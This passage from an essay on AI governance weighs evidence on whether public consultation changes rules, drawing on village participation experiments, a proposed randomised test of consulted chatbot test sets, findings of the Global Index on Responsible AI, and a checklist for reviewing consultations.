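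This is a serious problem for anyone who measures influence with a satisfaction survey. Everyone who answered the survey at the Bogotá hackathon was satisfied, but the Indonesian result suggests that they might have been just as satisfied if nobody ever used their work. A more favourable explanation of the Indonesian result is that the representatives may already have known what their neighbours wanted, so a vote had little to correct. But someone drafting AI rules in Brussels or Singapore is less likely to know what a clinic in Malawi needs.

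Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012), in *Reshaping Institutions*, tested a more ambitious programme in Sierra Leone, assigned by lottery to half of 236 villages. Each of those villages got grants of about $4,700 and visits from facilitators, who pressed villagers to include women and young people in decisions. The researchers fixed their measures in advance so that they couldn't search the data later for flattering results. They also watched villages make real decisions, such as choosing between salt and batteries as a gift, because people often give survey answers they think the programme's staff want to hear.

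The programme villages ended up with better local facilities and somewhat more economic activity. The programme had required participation for several years, but after it stopped doing so, the researchers found no lasting change in how villages made decisions, in their ability to act together or in the role of women and young people.

The material gains are weaker evidence for participation than they look, because the comparison villages received neither the grants nor the facilitators. Villages might have built the same latrines with the money alone. In Indonesia, both groups had project money, so they differed mainly in how projects were chosen. But both groups had some form of participation, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if an official in Jakarta had picked the projects alone.

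These results may not apply to AI rules. Villagers know whether their road floods, but about two-thirds of people in South Africa have a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to, according to a national survey of 3,095 people reported in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Asking the general public for views on a draft AI law might therefore change it even less than the Indonesian vote changed the choice of projects, though asking translators or nurses might change it more. The outcomes of AI rules are also harder to see than a finished well, because a good safety rule works by preventing something from happening.

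The small number of laws is another obstacle. A country passes one AI law, and the African Union has only 55 members, so nobody can randomly assign hundreds of national laws to consultation. Smaller pieces of work are more suitable. For example, a safety institute drafting 40 sets of questions for testing medical chatbots could pick 20 at random and send them to local nurses and translators for comment. Its own engineers would spend the same number of extra hours on the other 20. Otherwise, the consulted sets might improve only because somebody had spent longer on them.

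The institute would then run all 40 sets on chatbots with ten planted faults. If the sets made with consultation caught six faults on average and the others four, and this gap was large compared with the normal variation between sets, the local experts probably improved the tests. An experiment like this would cost little more than the consultation itself and, unlike a count of adopted comments, would measure whether the changed design works.

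### What the Global Index measures

The count of African states active on AI safety came from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. The second edition, published in July 2026, covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. A local expert in each country gathered the evidence. The scores combine three pillars: AI policy (including how far governments carry it out), civil society engagement and enabling conditions.

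It found that only 36 countries, or 27%, have working mechanisms for civil society organisations to take part in AI governance, and that consultations with several kinds of participant appear just 31 times in the worldwide record of implementation. The second figure may undercount consultations. Implementation means carrying out a policy, so the record may leave out consultations that governments held while they were still writing one.

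Publishing a policy doesn't by itself show that it has been put into practice. The second edition examines more closely than the first whether each framework has led to action. Researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in Global South countries. African governments have acted on about 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability.

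The standard for implementation is still fairly low, since evidence can include a budget, an oversight body, a monitoring system or a consultation. Uruguay's consultation would presumably qualify, and so might one in which officials ignored all ten comments they received. The published findings cover whether a channel for participation exists and operates, not whether any input changed a rule.

The scores also cannot show that participation makes governance better. Global North countries average 55 out of 100 and Global South countries 27, so any comparison between countries with and without civil society mechanisms is probably partly a comparison between rich and poor countries. Civil society engagement is also one of the pillars that make up the score, so stronger engagement automatically raises a country's score. A high regional rank doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Kenya and Ghana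 rank third and fourth in Africa, but the researchers documented AI uses of unacceptable risk in both.

Someone reviewing a single consultation will find the index most useful as a starting point. If it records a working mechanism in Ghana, the reviewer can ask for the minutes, the comments and the replies.

### Consultation without power

Researchers who study AI projects have mostly looked at how much power participants had. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Sloane, Moss and colleagues, warns of "participation-washing", in which a developer involves people to make a system look fair. Delgado, Yang and colleagues analysed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that projects usually consulted people about a system whose purpose somebody else had already decided. Participants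 could say how a tool should behave, for example, but seldom whether anyone should build it.

These studies are convincing about who held power but less informative about results, since people without a vote can still change a design. Local reviewers caught mistranslated prompts in the safety institutes' multilingual exercise. According to officials, a few sentences that DATA Uruguay submitted through a web form led to the issue of hidden human workers being included in a government strategy.

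Connected by Data's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* draws on participatory projects on every continent to argue that public participation can bring AI models and policies closer to what different publics want. A collection of cases can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens, because organisers are more likely to write up the projects that went well.

The evidence so far suggests that limited consultation works best when it gives drafters facts they lack and want. It does much less for requests that would require drafters to spend money or give up control, like the one for deadlines in Uruguay. A reviewer could test this by separating such requests from the rest before looking at the replies, then comparing what share of each group officials adopted. If officials adopted most of the other requests but none of those requiring money or control, a high overall adoption rate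 would be weak evidence of the participants' power.

### Signs a reviewer can check

- The organisers published the draft, every comment (attachments included) and the final text.
- Each request has a reply that gives a reason or points to a changed passage, and the passage really did change.
- The adopted requests came from more than one person or organisation.
- At least one of them cost the drafters something, such as money, a deadline or some control.
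- Drafters interviewed separately name the same passages as ones they would otherwise have written differently.
- The organisers decided in advance how they would judge whether the result worked, and somebody later went back to look.
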